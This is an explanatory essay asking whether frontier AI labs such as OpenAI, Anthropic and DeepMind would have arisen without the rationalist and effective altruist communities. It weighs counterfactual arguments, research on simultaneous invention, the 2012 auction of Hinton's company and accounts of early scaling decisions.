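# Would Frontier AI Labs Have Arisen Without the Rationalist Community?

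## What is being asked, and which links to rationalists are in dispute

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People from the rationalist community, a small intellectual movement around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, appear in the early history of all three. Members of this community worried about superhuman AI well before most computer scientists did, and wanted to keep it from destroying humanity. Some members and some critics now think the community helped start the companies that are racing to build it. Others reply that better methods, cheaper chips and the prospect of profit would have produced such companies anyway.

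### The technology

The models in question are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, or nodes, joined by connections. Each node combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), a journalist who interviewed the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for a 1984 article attributes the approach's strength to patterns of connection among nodes working at the same time. The rival tradition in AI relied on manipulating symbols by formal rules.

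A parameter is a number inside the network, usually one that sets how strongly one node affects another. Large models have billions of them. Training is the search for good parameter values. The network processes an example, and the training program measures how far the output was from the right answer, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions on a lot of data, the network also handles new examples. Deep learning is this procedure with many layers of nodes.

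Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a language model, as is the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, from late 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A company can train and sell a language model without believing that AGI is possible.

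### Rationalists and effective altruists

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The organisation is best known for warning against AI, but its original mission, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2013, when it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it was turning to mathematical research on how to keep such a system safe.

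The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel led a $100,000 matching fundraiser for it that winter and joined its board of advisers in February 2006. In May it held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. Scientists, entrepreneurs and investors met at the Summit every year until 2012 to discuss the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

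The community formed on blogs. The economist Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky set up a separate forum, LessWrong. Readers who came for essays on probability and the errors of human judgement also encountered the argument that a machine much cleverer than people might kill everyone.

Effective altruism began separately from the rationalist community, with a focus on charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many adherents later went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. By September 2026, the movement's ties to AI were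 conspicuous enough that Trump administration officials attacked it by name.

Rationalists and effective altruists overlap, but they are not the same group. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, about one in five respondents (664 of 3,060) called themselves effective altruists. Many writers nevertheless treat the two as one. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), by a blogger with friends deep inside the community, calls all of it "the EA formation". *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, describes a single community whose members called themselves Rationalists and, in later years, effective altruists. Merging the groups obscures the history of the labs. DeepMind was founded in 2010, a year before the name "effective altruism" was coined, so any influence the two groups had on its founding came from the rationalists. Anthropic was founded a decade later,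 and the ties that reporters describe there are mostly to effective altruists.

### The links

Most of the argument depends on three links. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, to Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. According to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, Hassabis and Thiel met at the Singularity Summit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. According to Metz and colleagues, he did so because he feared what AI would become under Google's chief executive, Larry Page, who looked forward to machines competing with people. Anthropic began in 2021 when Dario Amodei and other researchers who shared his worries about safety left OpenAI, and it drew early staff and money from people who took the same risks seriously.

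Amodei was in contact with the rationalists before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate on AI risk between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also lists a 2011 phone call with Amodei about the institute's work.

Few people dispute that these contacts took place, but there is disagreement about what they changed. Some of the boldest claims come from people close to the events. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and playing a critical part in the decision to start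 OpenAI.

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run LessWrong, made a similar claim, with regret. They said that rationalists, effective altruists and their ideas had played a "pretty substantial role" in founding all three labs, and thought the "counterfactual effect on AI timelines" was quite large. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, accepted that the influence existed and congratulated them on it.

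A target of the rationalists' criticism, two insiders and an outside admirer all agree, but their testimony is weaker than it looks. Altman was answering a man who had been publicly accusing AI companies of endangering everyone, and telling such a critic that he did much to accelerate AI is also a jab. Habryka and Pace reported an impression. None of the four explains in these passages what would have happened without the rationalists, so we can't judge the size of the effect from what they said.

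### Existence, date and character

These statements also mix separate questions. Habryka and Pace go from the founding of three companies to the timing of AI as a whole within a few lines, and Altman's post does the reverse. It helps to keep three questions apart.

- **Existence:** would there be any frontier labs today, whatever their names?
- **Date:** if so, when would they have reached a given milestone, such as a model like GPT-3?
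- **Character:** what would they have been like? This covers who controlled them, what they published, how many of their staff worked on safety and which customers they would refuse.

An everyday example shows how the answers can differ. Anna opens a bakery on Station Road in March, after a friend introduces her to a landlord. Two other bakers have been looking at premises on the same road. One would have opened in June and the other by Christmas, but both give up when they see Anna's sign.

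A counterfactual is what would have happened if one stated thing in the past had been different; here, if the friend had kept quiet. Suppose Anna would then have found a shop by herself in September. A speed-up is how much earlier an influence made something happen, so the friend's speed-up for Anna's bakery is six months. For the street it is only three, because the first rival would have been selling bread in June. A result is overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough to bring it about without the others. "A bakery on Station Road by Christmas" is overdetermined, since any of the three bakers would have supplied one, but "a bakery on Station Road in March" depended on the friend. If the friend also talked Anna into baking only rye, the friend changed what the street eats, perhaps for years.

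The friend therefore had no effect on existence, a modest effect on date and possibly a large effect on character. Showing that the friend was essential to *Anna's* shop says little about whether Station Road would have had bread without the friend. Similarly, even if DeepMind needed Thiel's money, it doesn't follow that frontier AI did. The opposite claim, that someone else would have opened a shop, is also hard to establish. Because the two rivals never opened, a later visitor has to work out how close they came from indirect signs, such as their enquiries to landlords.

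The size of a speed-up also depends on the milestone being measured, and it can shrink over time. In *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* (2025), Manheim imagines a history in which the public first encounters language models in spring 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release. Companies then discover that larger models work better and invest heavily, with the benefit of improved chips. By about 2027, they have made up most of the delay. That pace of catching up is debatable, but the claim that "rationalists sped up AI by two years" is unclear unless it specifies a milestone.

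### Three different things to remove

The phrase "without the rationalists" has at least three readings, and people in this debate slide between them.

**No Yudkowsky.** Altman's post is about Yudkowsky alone, so the matching thought experiment removes only him. Other people could have done parts of his work. Ray Kurzweil was already telling large audiences that machines would overtake humans, and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, had taken an interest in superintelligence through Kurzweil as well as through Yudkowsky. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year and had planned to win him over with chess. A founder that determined might well have found another way to reach Thiel or another rich enthusiast. On this reading, the labs would probably still have arisen, and any delay could have been short. But besides acting as a go-between,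 Yudkowsky co-founded the institute and created LessWrong, and nothing quite like LessWrong grew up around Kurzweil. It is hard to know how much of the community would have formed without him.

Removing the **whole community**, which is what Habryka and Pace were writing about, takes away the institute, the Summits, LessWrong, and the money and recruits that passed through them. It leaves the technology companies and their interest in neural networks. That interest was clear by the end of 2012, after Hinton and two students published a network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three researchers $12 million to join it. They then held an auction, which they stopped at $44 million with Baidu and Google still bidding, and chose Google. DeepMind, the only bidder with rationalist ties, had dropped out early.

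The ambition to build AGI would remain after this removal too. Page was talking about digital minds for his own reasons, and Hassabis would still have wanted to build AGI. But DeepMind's early funding and the fear behind OpenAI come into doubt, and so does Anthropic, since its founders came from OpenAI. On this reading, frontier labs still look likely to have arisen, at Google if nowhere else, but when they would have arisen and what they would have been like are both open questions.

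**No belief in AGI.** Manheim's story removes far more. In it, Yudkowsky never speaks to Hassabis or Altman, Hinton never becomes worried, and nobody treats AGI as more than far-future science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Hinton and his students still build their image network, and engineers still develop the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because they want better machine translation. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies sell language models as one more cloud service. Progress is slower at first. Hardly anyone works on safety, and companies treat each failure as a fault to patch. As Manheim says outright, none of this is evidence; a story can show that an outcome is conceivable but not that it is likely. Still, it is useful to see the story's outcomes together: frontier AI exists, it comes later, and its character is very different.

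The choice among these readings can settle the argument before anyone considers the evidence. A critic can make the rationalists look decisive by imagining a world in which nobody believes in AGI and attributing the whole difference to them, although Page, Kurzweil and many researchers held that belief independently. A defender can instead remove only Yudkowsky and assume that his friends would have carried on as before, which makes the rationalists look harmless.

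"Without the rationalists" will therefore mean without the community, unless stated otherwise. Amodei is still a gifted researcher and Thiel is still rich, but they never meet these ideas, or each other, through this network. The part of effective altruism that took up AI risk is also removed, since much of its interest in the subject came from the rationalists, but the part that buys malaria nets remains. The hardest person to classify is Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought concern about AI risk to a much wider public. He held an academic post and had his own reasons for concern, but he had also co-edited a volume on global catastrophes to which Yudkowsky contributed chapters. Counting him as part of the community gives it more credit for OpenAI's founding.

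## The case that frontier AI would have come anyway

The case that frontier AI would have come anyway is a list of what remains once the rationalist community is removed, together with a general claim about how inventions happen. It has five premises:

1. University researchers developed neural networks before there was a rationalist community, and they would have carried on without one.
2. Video games paid for the chips that neural networks turned out to need.
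3. Large companies had profitable uses for neural networks and plenty of money to spend on them.
4. Many people in computing already wanted to build a machine that thinks.
5. When the means of making something are at hand and many people want it, someone makes it, whoever happens to drop out.

If all five premises hold, frontier AI would have been built without the rationalists, though by different people and perhaps at a different time. Two LessWrong commenters give the fullest versions of the argument, one in reply to Manheim's story and the other in reply to Habryka and Pace. Both have some reason to defend their own forum, but anyone can check a premise about chips or company takeovers. Both think the rationalists had some effect. The first describes Yudkowsky's introductions as a catalyst that slightly sped up something many people were already attempting.

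### Methods, chips and ambition

Another commenter answered Habryka and Pace with only a list of people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The dates support this, since all four were working on AI before LessWrong opened in 2009. Hinton had been doing so since the early 1970s. LeCun trained a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter published a widely used network for handling sequences in 1997, and Bengio's group published a neural language model in 2003.

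Academic research on neural networks was long established, but few people kept it going. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) reports that most researchers had given up on neural networks by the turn of the millennium. Those who persisted often left the term "neural network" out of the papers they submitted, to avoid putting off other scientists. Hinton's own university refused for years to hire a second professor to work alongside him. So the methods did not depend on rationalists, but for about a decade they did depend on a small number of stubborn people, which counts against the view that individuals never matter.

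The commenter answering Habryka and Pace argues that gamers keep buying graphics cards, and chipmakers keep improving them, whether or not anyone believes in AGI. As computation gets cheaper, more people can afford to try a large model, until one of them gets a striking result and persuades investors. This account doesn't require anyone to have unusual foresight. The commenter had done fringe AI projects for fun and expected that other hobbyists would have noticed the same opportunity.

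The ambition was widespread. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in written conversation, and philosophy students still learn about the test in their first year. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Robot uprisings were common in films and novels, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, like Kurzweil, published forecasts of when computers would match the brain. The commenter answering Manheim concludes that once neural networks improved, somebody would have tried them on the board game Go or used them to build a better chatbot.

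A commenter in the same discussion points to solar power, which languished for a couple of decades because there was little excitement or market pressure, even though anyone could have pursued the technology. The commenter also asks whether Microsoft and Facebook would have worked on language models at all if they had been left to lead the field. Many people dreamed of AGI, but that alone would not have funded a lab. Hinton did the most to revive the methods, yet he came to disagree with Hassabis about whether AGI was a sensible goal. The case therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that companies would pay.

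### The auction of Hinton's company

Companies paid a great deal for AI researchers early on. Within days of the image-recognition paper, Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, contacted Hinton, whom he had met at an academic workshop. Baidu offered $12 million for a few years' work from Hinton and his two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky. Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed.

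He and the students reasoned that a large company would pay far more to buy a firm than to hire three academics. So they formed a company, DNNresearch, with no products and no plans to make any. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the two-year-old DeepMind bid for it.

According to Metz, Hinton ran the sale by email in December 2012 from a hotel room during the field's main annual conference at Lake Tahoe, and he concealed the bidders' names from one another. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind offered its own shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, returned, and finally quit at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton suspended the auction close to midnight to get some sleep. The next day he told Google's bidders, who thought he was joking, that he would sell to them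 without asking for more.

The bidders had different reasons for bidding. DeepMind wanted to build AGI. Microsoft had already used neural networks in a product demonstration. Late in 2012, its head of research, Rick Rashid, spoke English on stage while a computer translated his words into spoken Chinese. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska credited Hinton's work for this, in remarks to Wired that the University of Washington (2013) republished. At Baidu, Yu wanted his superiors to take deep learning seriously, and by the end he felt the bidding had persuaded them to.

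Google had been courting Hinton for some time. It had given his research group $600,000, Vator reported, and he had spent the previous summer with its engineers in California. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, later told MIT Technology Review that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Google was using size as a recruiting pitch before OpenAI existed, though people often credit OpenAI with the idea of simply making networks much larger.

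The auction is the best single piece of evidence for the third premise. Three rich companies competed for three people, and the winner paid nearly $15 million per person. DeepMind's presence made no visible difference to the price. If Google had stayed away, Baidu or Microsoft would probably have bought the company. Microsoft was the more likely buyer, since Hinton's bad back ruled out travelling to China. By the end of 2012, a technology giant would have hired the leaders of deep learning even if one of the bidders had dropped out.

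Others soon followed. Facebook announced in December 2013 that LeCun would head its new research centre, and Amazon set up a machine learning laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, as the machine learning researcher Braun (2014) recorded. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *What the AI Insiders Knew*, a retrospective by the software consultancy Tag1, puts the price at over $500 million and reports that venture capital investment in AI rose from under $3 billion in 2012 to nearly $75 billion in 2020.

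These later figures are larger, but they are much weaker evidence than the auction. Rationalists may have helped DeepMind survive long enough for Google to buy it, and DeepMind and OpenAI already existed when the investment boom happened. Metz lists both among the competitors whose rivalry sped up the field. Citing the boom to show that the rationalists made no difference assumes that it would have happened without them.

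What the companies were buying also differs from what a frontier lab does. Speech recognition, photo search and translation are narrow products, and a company can want all of them without training a general-purpose model at enormous cost. Defenders of the argument rely on the fifth premise to get from such products to a frontier lab.

### Simultaneous discovery

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours ahead of a rival, Elisha Gray. If Bell had not filed, the world would still have had telephones. When several people independently make the same discovery, sociologists call it a multiple.

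In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. The steamboat had five claimants, as the writer Kevin Kelly notes in *Progression of the Inevitable*. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

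The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In AI, universities and chipmakers supplied the knowledge and tools. The two sides disagree about whether enough people were paying attention to the right problem.

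Merton had gone further in 1961, when he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery made by only one person is the exception, and often others would have made it too if they hadn't heard the news and stopped.

More recently, Michaël Bikard's *Idea twins* (2020) replaced the hand-picked lists with an automated search. Scientists who think two papers deserve joint credit for a discovery tend to cite them side by side, so Bikard searched the literature for papers that other authors regularly pair in this way. The search found 10,927 pairs, which Bikard scored on criteria including how similar the texts were and how close together the papers appeared. This method applies the logic of twin studies to ideas. If two teams have the same idea and only one makes progress with it, the difference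 must lie in something other than the idea.

### How often there is a second inventor

None of these collections shows how often a discovery has a second discoverer. To measure that, one has to start from all discoveries, including those with only one discoverer, but Ogburn and Thomas looked only for multiples. Critics also attacked them for being vague about what counted as the same discovery.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists, and 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure, 2.9%, for teams working out protein structures.

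Suppose a scientist abandons an idea, and each year there is a 2–3% chance that someone else publishes it. At that rate, 54% to 67% of abandoned ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). In an example from the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had failed for 20 years to solve a problem. When Soviet and American mathematicians began talking freely again around 1990, he took it to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

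Those figures describe an average idea, but more researchers work on important ones. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10% instead of 2–3%, the chance that an idea goes 20 years without being rediscovered falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that major ideas are robust but minor ones are not.

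Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, tested the important cases directly. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline, which its editors had not compiled with multiple invention in mind, and looked for rivals to each. For 105 of them, someone else had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and for 72, someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. This is much better evidence for the fifth premise than Ogburn and Thomas's list, but it covers only inventions that somebody made. The timeline omits opportunities that everyone passed up, a problem that Bikard raises in London Business School's *What makes your ideas succeed?*

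Even a high rate of rediscovery allows a long delay. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, it takes about seven years to reach even odds, compared with one year if the chance is 50%. Frontier AI could therefore have been close to certain to arrive within a couple of decades and still have come most of a decade late.

The rate that fits frontier AI depends on how promising it looked beforehand. Clancy thinks discoveries are fragile when people see their importance only in hindsight, because few people are working on them and a single departure can leave nobody. Potter is less worried, because multiples were common in a timeline that includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction. But Potter did not count the two kinds separately and calls this weak evidence. Neural networks in general stopped being neglected in 2012, as the auction shows, but nobody was bidding for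 very large language models that year.

### Having the idea and paying for it

Money is the more serious difficulty. Gray needed only a workshop to compete with Bell, but a second person with the idea of a giant language model needed millions of dollars of compute and an employer willing to pay for a product with no obvious customer. Research on multiples mostly concerns whether a second person had the same idea, so it offers little evidence about whether that person could have funded it.

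In 33 of Potter's 105 cases with a rival, the rival got no further than a description or a failed attempt. Julius Lilienfeld patented a design for something like a transistor in 1926, but nobody could have made it work with the materials of the time, and Bell Labs filed for its own transistor 22 years later. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald took the right approach to making ammonia, using high pressure and metal catalysts, but he failed, and Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded.

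Some evidence also counts against the assumption that industry picks up whatever ideas are available. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, compared simultaneous discoveries made in different places and found that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic work done far from the centres of commercial research in its field. Companies hardly overlooked Hinton's group after 2012, though.

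Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that training keeps getting cheaper. A training run that looks reckless at one price looks like an ordinary research project at a tenth of it. Developers also don't have to scale up all at once. The commenter answering Habryka and Pace expects that "boring" applications would have led to the same result, with a company enlarging its translation system because larger ones translate better, earning more from it, and enlarging it again.

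This preserves the claim that frontier AI would have existed but somewhat weakens the claim that it would have come on time, because waiting for a lower price is a delay. The length of the wait depends on how much more a believer in AGI will spend than a sceptic. Suppose the price of compute halves every two years and a believer pays $8 million for a training run. A sceptical manager who can justify only $1 million has to wait for three halvings, or six years. If translation and search have already raised that manager's budget to $4 million, the wait is two years.

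## The case that rationalist networks brought it forward by years

The opposing case also starts from the gap between what believers in AGI and sceptics will spend. If believers pay for a training run years before anyone else would, then whoever helped them get their own labs made that run happen sooner.

The commenter who answered Habryka and Pace rejects this case but gives the clearest step-by-step version of it. Before making the argument about graphics cards, the commenter tried to reconstruct their reasoning. On this account, people worried about AGI help companies like DeepMind start early. Because these companies aim to build AGI, they don't settle for narrow products that bring in a little more revenue each year. The aim also makes it easier to justify spending a few million dollars to train one general model, which would seem far-fetched at a company that sells translation. The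 results attract money and talent, and chipmakers get orders earlier than they otherwise would have.

Habryka never laid out the argument this neatly. In January 2023 he wrote the passage that Cowen quoted, for people using a Berkeley office that his team was about to close. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces it with his hedges. He says the effect "does sure feel" large, and he is "quite uncertain" about whether he wishes the labs didn't exist. His message from October 2022 comes closer to an argument. He wrote that hearing about the danger had made people race rather than hesitate. He also thought that worried people were responsible for a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI, which suggested to him that thinking about AGI all day makes a researcher better at producing it. He acknowledged another possible explanation, that the community attracts intelligent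 people who are open to weird ideas. In that case, some of them would have done well in AI anyway.

One commenter on *What just happened?*, the 2026 post that opened a series by the researcher Richard Ngo, thinks warnings about AGI were bound to start a race to build it. In the commenter's view, if enough people hear that AGI will matter more than anything else, some will try to build it. A few will do so because they don't accept that it is dangerous, and others because they accept the danger and decide that careful people had better build it first.

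The founders' words fit the second type. The philosopher Émile Torres collected several examples in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote in 2015, the year OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk signed a letter in 2023 asking labs to pause training the largest models, and four months later announced a new lab, xAI.

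### Why believers might be hard to replace

Late in 2023, a LessWrong post urged OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to shut down. One commenter answered the usual objection, that other labs would take their place, by arguing that they might not. All three labs were led by people who believed in AGI and had started when it was close to a taboo subject, in a field that had been through several "winters" (slumps in funding after exaggerated promises). They had also acted against their financial interest, since investors showed little enthusiasm for AGI research in the early 2010s. The commenter thought that businesses left to themselves would have moved slowly towards AGI and got there eventually, perhaps decades later.

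Another commenter replied with the example of Bell, Gray and the telephone. The answer was that a frontier lab is more like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb. Such a project needs to bring together talented staff, a leader with a vision, billions of dollars, and somebody who can raise those billions for an idea that sounds absurd. If one organisation in five has each of these four things, and they are independent of one another, only one in 625 has all four. The bomb-makers also had equations showing that a bomb was possible, whereas nobody had such an equation for AGI.

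This is a good reply to the research on multiples, but the four ingredients are not independent, since a company with money can hire talent. Google had both after the auction, and its chief executive looked forward to digital minds. It lacked only someone willing to bet heavily on one general model.

The same commenter said that no major organisation outside the three labs had a serious plan for reaching AGI, and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, couldn't match OpenAI's GPT-4 despite all its resources. But *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, gives later figures from a model capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. In July 2024 Meta's largest Llama model scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 drew level with OpenAI's o3. Meta got that close although LeCun, its best-known AI scientist, had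 never accepted the rationalists' arguments about risk. So a company can reach the frontier without rationalist beliefs among its leaders. It is harder to say whether such a company would have gone there first, because Meta was following a route that OpenAI had already shown to work.

### From the aim to the training run

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. The second post in his series, *What just happened?* (2026), contains the detail that the LessWrong comments lack. It is about alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Ngo thinks they did a great deal to advance the technology they feared.

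His main example is the growth of OpenAI's GPT models. Alec Radford and Sutskever did most of the work on the first. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that existing methods would keep producing more capable systems if they were given much more computing power. He pushed for GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction more than resources.

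Amodei said safety was a large part of the reason. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo believes Amodei also hoped to increase OpenAI's lead over China. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, quotes an account in which many OpenAI researchers doubted that the plan would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei had the backing of other leaders and got his way.

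This is the strongest evidence that belief led to spending. OpenAI existed to build AGI, but the believers in scale there still had to overcome their colleagues' doubts. A manager at a company that sold advertising would presumably have had a harder time persuading colleagues.

DeepMind also aimed to build AGI and had Google's money, but it paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. Hassabis and David Silver, a senior scientist there, expected progress to come from new algorithms and insights. Hassabis doubted that a system could learn much from language without some contact with the world it describes. As Ngo remembers it, when the safety researcher Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AGI might be about six years away, almost nobody at the company except Legg was sympathetic. Legg had started a secretive AGI team, which some of Ngo's friends called the "danger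 team". Its members spent a while on a huge simulated world where artificial creatures were supposed to evolve intelligence by hunting and eating one another, but Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

According to Ngo, DeepMind began a real push for large language models only after Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he could tell his new colleagues to hurry without revealing this. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

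A lab can evidently want to build AGI, have the money, and still not train a giant language model. This weakens the general claim that wanting AGI leads to large training runs. It also makes the few people who believed in scale look more important, since one of them had to change employers before DeepMind came to share that belief.

### When the replacements share a cause

Ngo also objects to the claim that frontier AI was overdetermined. At each stage, people inside the labs told themselves that someone else would go ahead if they held back, but the most likely "someone else" was usually another lab full of people who said they were worried about AI. OpenAI's founders feared what Google would do with DeepMind. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic already had a chatbot, Claude, which it had held back.

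In the bakery example, suppose Anna's friend had also told the two rival bakers about Station Road. The street would still appear to have three independent chances of getting a bakery, but if the friend had kept quiet, it would have had none. Counting rivals can therefore show that an outcome was overdetermined only if the rivals would have been there anyway.

The argument that the nearest rivals had a common origin works well against anyone who cites Anthropic as proof that OpenAI was replaceable. It does not apply to Baidu and Microsoft, which bid for Hinton's company for their own reasons, or to the Google engineers who designed the transformer for translation. To conclude that nobody else would have done what OpenAI did until years later, one must also show that those engineers would have stopped at translation.

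Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and he regards the launch of ChatGPT as one of the events that most accelerated AI. If rationalists brought this boom forward even slightly, they had a large effect, but the size of the boom doesn't show how much of it was due to them.

### Critics with other values

Habryka and Ngo regret the race because they fear that AI could destroy humanity. Torres considers rationalists and effective altruists the greater danger, but reaches a similar conclusion about what caused the race. Torres wrote in Salon that without the "doomers" there probably wouldn't be an AGI race at all right now. Torres cites the money that worried investors gave DeepMind and Anthropic, and the mailing lists, blogs and conferences through which Yudkowsky spread the idea of AGI.

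Torres is hostile, but much of this is not independent confirmation because it relies partly on Altman's post about Yudkowsky. Torres also concedes that Altman was "partly trolling".

Torres has also argued more broadly, in a 2024 paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that a bundle of overlapping ideologies drives the pursuit of AGI. They call it TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of all seven hope that technology will remake humanity, but the ideologies otherwise differ a good deal. Cosmists, for instance, look forward to sentient machines and uploaded minds spreading beyond Earth and re-engineering the universe. Globaia names Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, as cosmism's leading figure.

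Rationalism is one of the seven ideologies in the TESCREAL bundle. If the whole bundle produced the labs, removing the rationalists, and even the effective altruists, would still leave the transhumanists and the cosmists, some of whom wanted AGI before LessWrong existed. The TESCREAL argument therefore gives much more support to the claim that belief in AGI mattered than to the claim that the rationalists did.

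Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) emphasizes the role of a single company. In a passage that Ngo quotes, she calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable" and attributes it to the company's billionaire backers, its unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, connections and talent for raising money. Rationalists can take credit for a good part of the ideology and some of the fear that moved Musk to fund the company, but not for Altman's fundraising talent. Hao also says that the race to build giant models "could only ever" have started at OpenAI. Ngo agrees with much of her diagnosis but rejects that claim, arguing that she doesn't take Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, seriously enough. He is right. OpenAI's choices would matter even if the race would have started elsewhere several years later, which is a much weaker claim than Hao's.

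Hao also notes that the idea of inevitability was useful to OpenAI, because its leaders could defend each risky model as preparation for something that was coming regardless. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the same charge against the whole industry. The suspicion is reasonable, since people who profit from a race have a motive to call it unstoppable, but they could still be correct.

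### Where the ambition came from

Several of the people who mattered most did not get their belief in AGI from rationalists. Anyone who argues that rationalist networks brought frontier labs forward by years has to account for this.

Legg has the most direct link to the rationalist community. Torres found that he contributed to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, and that he was active on LessWrong very early. But he had also worked for Goertzel, and in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he traced his expectation of AGI to a Kurzweil book he read in about 2001. He then wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence at a Swiss AI institute that Schmidhuber helped to run. Without Yudkowsky he would very probably still have wanted to build AGI, though he might have worried about it less.

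Schmidhuber and Page lack this link. Schmidhuber has often said that he has wanted to build a machine smarter than himself since he was a teenager. He wrote his thesis on programs that learn how to learn in 1987, when Yudkowsky was a small child. Page told an interviewer in 2000, when the Singularity Institute was a few months old, that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google.

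Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. By the time he and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, he was already committed to AI and looking for an investor, and the rationalists introduced him to one. Sutskever's connection to the rationalists is less direct. He came to neural networks as Hinton's student, and rationalist ideas affected his career mainly through Musk and Altman, who recruited him to OpenAI.

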